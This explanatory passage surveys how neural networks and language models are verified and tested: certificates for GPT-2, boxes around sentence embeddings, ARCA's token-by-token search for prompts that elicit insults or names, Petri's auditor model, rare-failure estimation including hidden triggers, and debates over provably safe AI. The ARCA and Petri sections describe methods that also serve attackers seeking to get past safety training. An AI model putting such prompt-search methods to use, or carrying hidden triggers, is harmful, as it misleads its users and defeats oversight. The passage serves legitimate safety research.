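No tool found a counterexample, and the proposers warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, so ACT's perfect score may not show that it is sound. The other results show that the leading tools can fail to verify even a two- or three-layer transformer within the time limit.

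### Bounds on GPT-2

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as either vision transformer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether slight changes to the embeddings can change GPT-2's most likely next token, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The method certified that the token stays the same for 20 of 50 inputs under changes of up to 0.002.

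These certificates are weaker than proofs. The method multiplies its estimate of the error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 27 of the 50 inputs, but attacks broke two of the certificates in the paper's experiments, so the factor had to rise to 2. With a factor of 2, no attack broke a certificate in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but a certificate is supposed to remove the need to rely on failed attacks.

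The radius is also tiny. The individual numbers in GPT-2's token embeddings are typically around 0.1 in size, so replacing a word with another ordinary word changes many of them by far more than 0.002. A certificate for one prompt probably doesn't cover any rewording of it. It also covers only the next token, so certifying a 500-token answer this way would require a verifier to succeed 500 times in a row.

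*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the CORA verifier to bound open-weight language models, including GPT-2, one block at a time. This takes about 1.4 minutes per block for each sample, or 17 minutes for GPT-2's 12 blocks. These bounds don't by themselves establish what the whole model does, because that requires passing the full range of outputs from one block to the next, and the range can grow at each step.

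Memory also limits bound propagation, which usually requires all the weights and the slopes of the bounding lines to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread the weights and slopes over several processors by adapting two techniques from the training of large models. This makes room for larger networks but does not solve the problem of loose bounds.

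Work on the bounds themselves continues. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal by NeuralSAT's developers for verifying large GPT models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

### Boxes around sentences

The competition's safeNLP benchmark avoids these difficulties by verifying only small classifiers that work on top of a language model. One of its two networks recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is human, which matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The other recognises medical queries. Marco Casadio and the other proposers suggest that such verified networks could act as filters for larger systems.

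The proposers started with a sentence that the network should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?", and generated variations of it. They changed letters or words in some and used the language model Vicuna to rephrase the whole sentence in others. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned each version into numbers, which the proposers reduced to 30 per sentence. The set X was the smallest box that contained all the versions.

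The best tools easily handle a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems. But the proofs are about the boxes, and it is less clear what they establish about sentences.

A new rewording may fall outside the box. Suppose the box was built from 100 versions and someone writes another of the same kind. For each of the 30 numbers, the new version has a 2 in 101 chance of being the highest or lowest of the 101, which would put it outside the box. If the numbers vary independently, the chance that all 30 stay inside is (99/101)^30, or about 55 per cent. The proof would then give no guarantee for nearly half of new rewordings, even though it is correct.

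A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence. Most points in the box lie between the known sentences, and the competition checks only that the classifier gives the wrong answer for the counterexample's 30 numbers. To settle whether a real sentence can produce exactly those numbers, the verifier would have to include Sentence-BERT, which would raise the same difficulties as any other transformer.

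### Searching token by token

Search avoids part of this problem, because it can try real prompts on the whole model. An early method, ARCA, comes from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and colleagues. The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) for a prompt x and an output o. For instance, the score may be high if the prompt is polite and the output is insulting. ARCA then looks for a pair that maximises

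φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where p(o | x) is the probability that the model continues x with o, and λ sets how much that counts. The second term gives the search partial credit as the intended output becomes more likely.

ARCA changes one token at a time. Testing every token in every position of a 20-token prompt would take two million runs, so ARCA first uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement. These estimates are unreliable because embeddings lie far apart, and the gradient at one token may not predict the score at another well. ARCA therefore averages the estimates from several random tokens, then tests only the most promising replacements exactly. With 32 candidates per position, one pass over the prompt would need 640 exact tests. ARCA optimises the output tokens in the same way.

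On GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, ARCA found prompts that led to derogatory statements about celebrities, French prompts that the model continued in English, and prompts that produced a particular person's name. Many of the prompts were nonsense that users were unlikely to write. Attackers use similar searches to find prompts that get past a model's safety training.

More recent tools often have a language model conduct the search. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model receives written instructions on what to investigate, then holds simulated conversations with the target model and can change its approach during them. A third model scores the transcripts. Petri's prompts are more natural than ARCA's, and its search can cover long conversations and tool use. Like ARCA, Petri can find failures but cannot rule them out.

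### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Testers who cannot rule out failures can estimate how often they occur. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts. The chance that n random prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If all n prompts pass, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For a million passes, this gives the limit of three failures per million mentioned in the introduction. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could produce 3,000 failures daily. The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Some verification tools now offer similar guarantees. NNV, for example, has a statistical method that scales better to large networks than its proofs do, though Ladner and colleagues note that the method's guarantees are only probabilistic.

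The tester needs a better method than random trials to estimate much rarer failures. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared two approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024).

*Importance sampling* draws more of the prompts likely to cause a failure, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose a model fails only if two positions both contain the token "zebra", which normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each. The failure rate is then 1 in 100 million. If the tester raises both probabilities to one half, a quarter of the samples fail. This makes failures 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million times more common, so the tester divides a quarter by 25 million to recover the original rate.

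*Activation extrapolation* can estimate how often a model would produce a rare failure, even if the tester never finds one. The tester runs the model on ordinary prompts, records the activations in its last layer, and estimates how often such activations would produce the failure. One version splits each record into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is wrong if the parts are not independent.

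Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that the model would choose one particular next token, given prompts drawn from simple distributions in which each token was independent of the others. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

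But importance sampling relies on search. If the search misses the prompts that cause most of the failures, the estimate will usually be far too low. Wu and Hilton are interested in activation extrapolation partly because it might detect a risk even when nobody can find an example, as with a hidden trigger, though their experiments don't show that it can.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, extrapolates from prompts instead of from the model's internal numbers. A model that samples its answers may respond badly to a prompt only once in a million attempts. The researchers estimated this probability for each test prompt and found that the highest value in a set rises predictably as the set grows, which let them forecast it for sets up to a thousand times larger. The forecast is useful for planning a release, but assumes users will write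 prompts like those in the test.

### Proofs based on understanding the model

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove how well it performs without checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, tests this on small transformers that receive several numbers and return the largest. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs, few enough for the researchers to check them all and compare the results with their proofs.

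The network has a single attention layer, which gives larger numbers more attention and copies the number that receives the most. A proof can use this to bound how much attention the largest number receives when the next largest is at least a certain distance below it, and then show that the other numbers cannot outweigh it. One such case covers many inputs, so the proof doesn't have to treat them separately.

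One study developed 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and generally gave weaker guarantees. One group of proofs, much shorter than checking every input, guaranteed an accuracy of about 95 per cent, although the true figure was above 99.9 per cent. The gap came mainly from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation of the network didn't cover. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof must allow for them all adding up, and this allowance grows with every step of the calculation.

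*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) designs the network so that an SMT solver can represent it, then checks claims about *circuits*, the small parts that perform particular tasks. For a simple task such as choosing the right closing bracket, the solver can either prove that a circuit matches a short program on every input in a declared set or return a counterexample. Verifying whole language models is explicitly outside the paper's scope, and using the solver directly remains intractable at the size of GPT-2.

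### No formula for "harmful"

Even with faster solvers and tighter bounds, a verifier needs a property to prove. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for verifying properties beyond local robustness. It can check whether a network that models a damped pendulum ever predicts a gain in energy. It can also check that an image classifier makes only mild mistakes. Suppose that mistaking a hamster for a mouse counts as an error of 1, and mistaking it for a lorry counts as 10. If a network shown a hamster gives "mouse" a probability of 25 per cent and "lorry" 5 per cent, its expected error is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The verifier must show that this number stays below a limit for all permitted changes to the image.

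Formulas can also be written for some specialised language models. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a version of GPT-2 that turns the description of an engineering part into an ordered list of operations. Engineers can write rules about such a list, and a model checker can calculate the probability that the language model breaks them. That probability includes lists that the language model would never produce if it always chose the most likely token, but would eventually produce if it sampled its tokens.

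Nobody has a comparable formula for a harmful answer. The same dosing advice may help a nurse and endanger a patient, and a request that looks harmless may be one step in a harmful plan spread over several conversations.

Developers can train a second network, the judge, to score the answers for harm, and require every score to stay below a limit. This property is precise, and a verifier could in principle treat the two networks as one. But a proof would show only that the scores stay below the limit, and the judge may score some answers wrongly. A search has the same weakness. If ARCA maximises a score for insults, it may find text that the scoring model wrongly rates as insulting. People can read the text and reject these false alarms, but they never see the insults that the model rates too low.

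### The dispute over guarantees

Some researchers want to prove properties of the software around a model instead. Suppose a program carries out a language model's payment instructions but requires a person's approval for any payment above £1,000. An ordinary software verifier can prove that this rule holds whatever the model outputs, so the proof covers all 10^100 prompts and the verifier doesn't need to examine the model.

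Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro take this idea much further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that proofs are the only way to control AI systems more capable than people, since no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. Under their proposal, powerful systems would run only on hardware and software that require proof that the systems comply with set rules. AI could find the proofs, which simple programs could then check.

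David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has a mathematical *world model* that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a *safety specification* that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling out harm entirely.

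Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only if the symbols describe it accurately. He argues that no adequate description exists for the threats that worry people most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a model of what the sequence does in the human body. Even with a good model, the verifier would need detailed measurements of the particular situation. A guarantee about a machine also holds only while nobody alters the machine, so somebody has to keep inspecting it. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

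Supporters of the approach, including Nora Ammann of the British research agency ARIA, reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can allow for everything that might plausibly happen, much as a relaxation allows more behaviour than the real network has. If the safety specification holds in all those cases, it also holds in the real one. This answers part of Dickson's objection, but the specification can't be proved if the model allows too much, and a proof won't guarantee safety if the model omits something that could really happen.

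Another reply is to choose properties that can be proved with less knowledge of the world. For example, a DNA printer could accept only sequences that an approved laboratory has digitally signed. Proving that the printer's software enforces this rule requires no biology. The laboratory must then judge which sequences are harmful, and the printer must still be protected from tampering. Rules of this kind are probably the most useful part of the programme for many practical risks.

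In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark suggests not deploying the most powerful networks at all. People would instead use them to discover algorithms, then have AI write these as ordinary programs with proofs that they are correct. He compares this to asking someone who has invented a new way to steer rockets to write the method down, rather than putting them at the controls.

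Tegmark reports that AI systems could prove existing programs correct in 96 per cent of test cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When they had to write the program as well as the proof, they succeeded in 27 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the programming language. He expects these figures to improve quickly and notes that a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python.

In all these tests a person supplied the specification. Tegmark conjectures that more capable networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into code, but that wouldn't provide a specification for tasks people can't define. A proof can show that a navigation program reaches its destination within a fuel limit, but it is unclear what a proof would have to show about a program that comforts a grieving person or summarises a novel.
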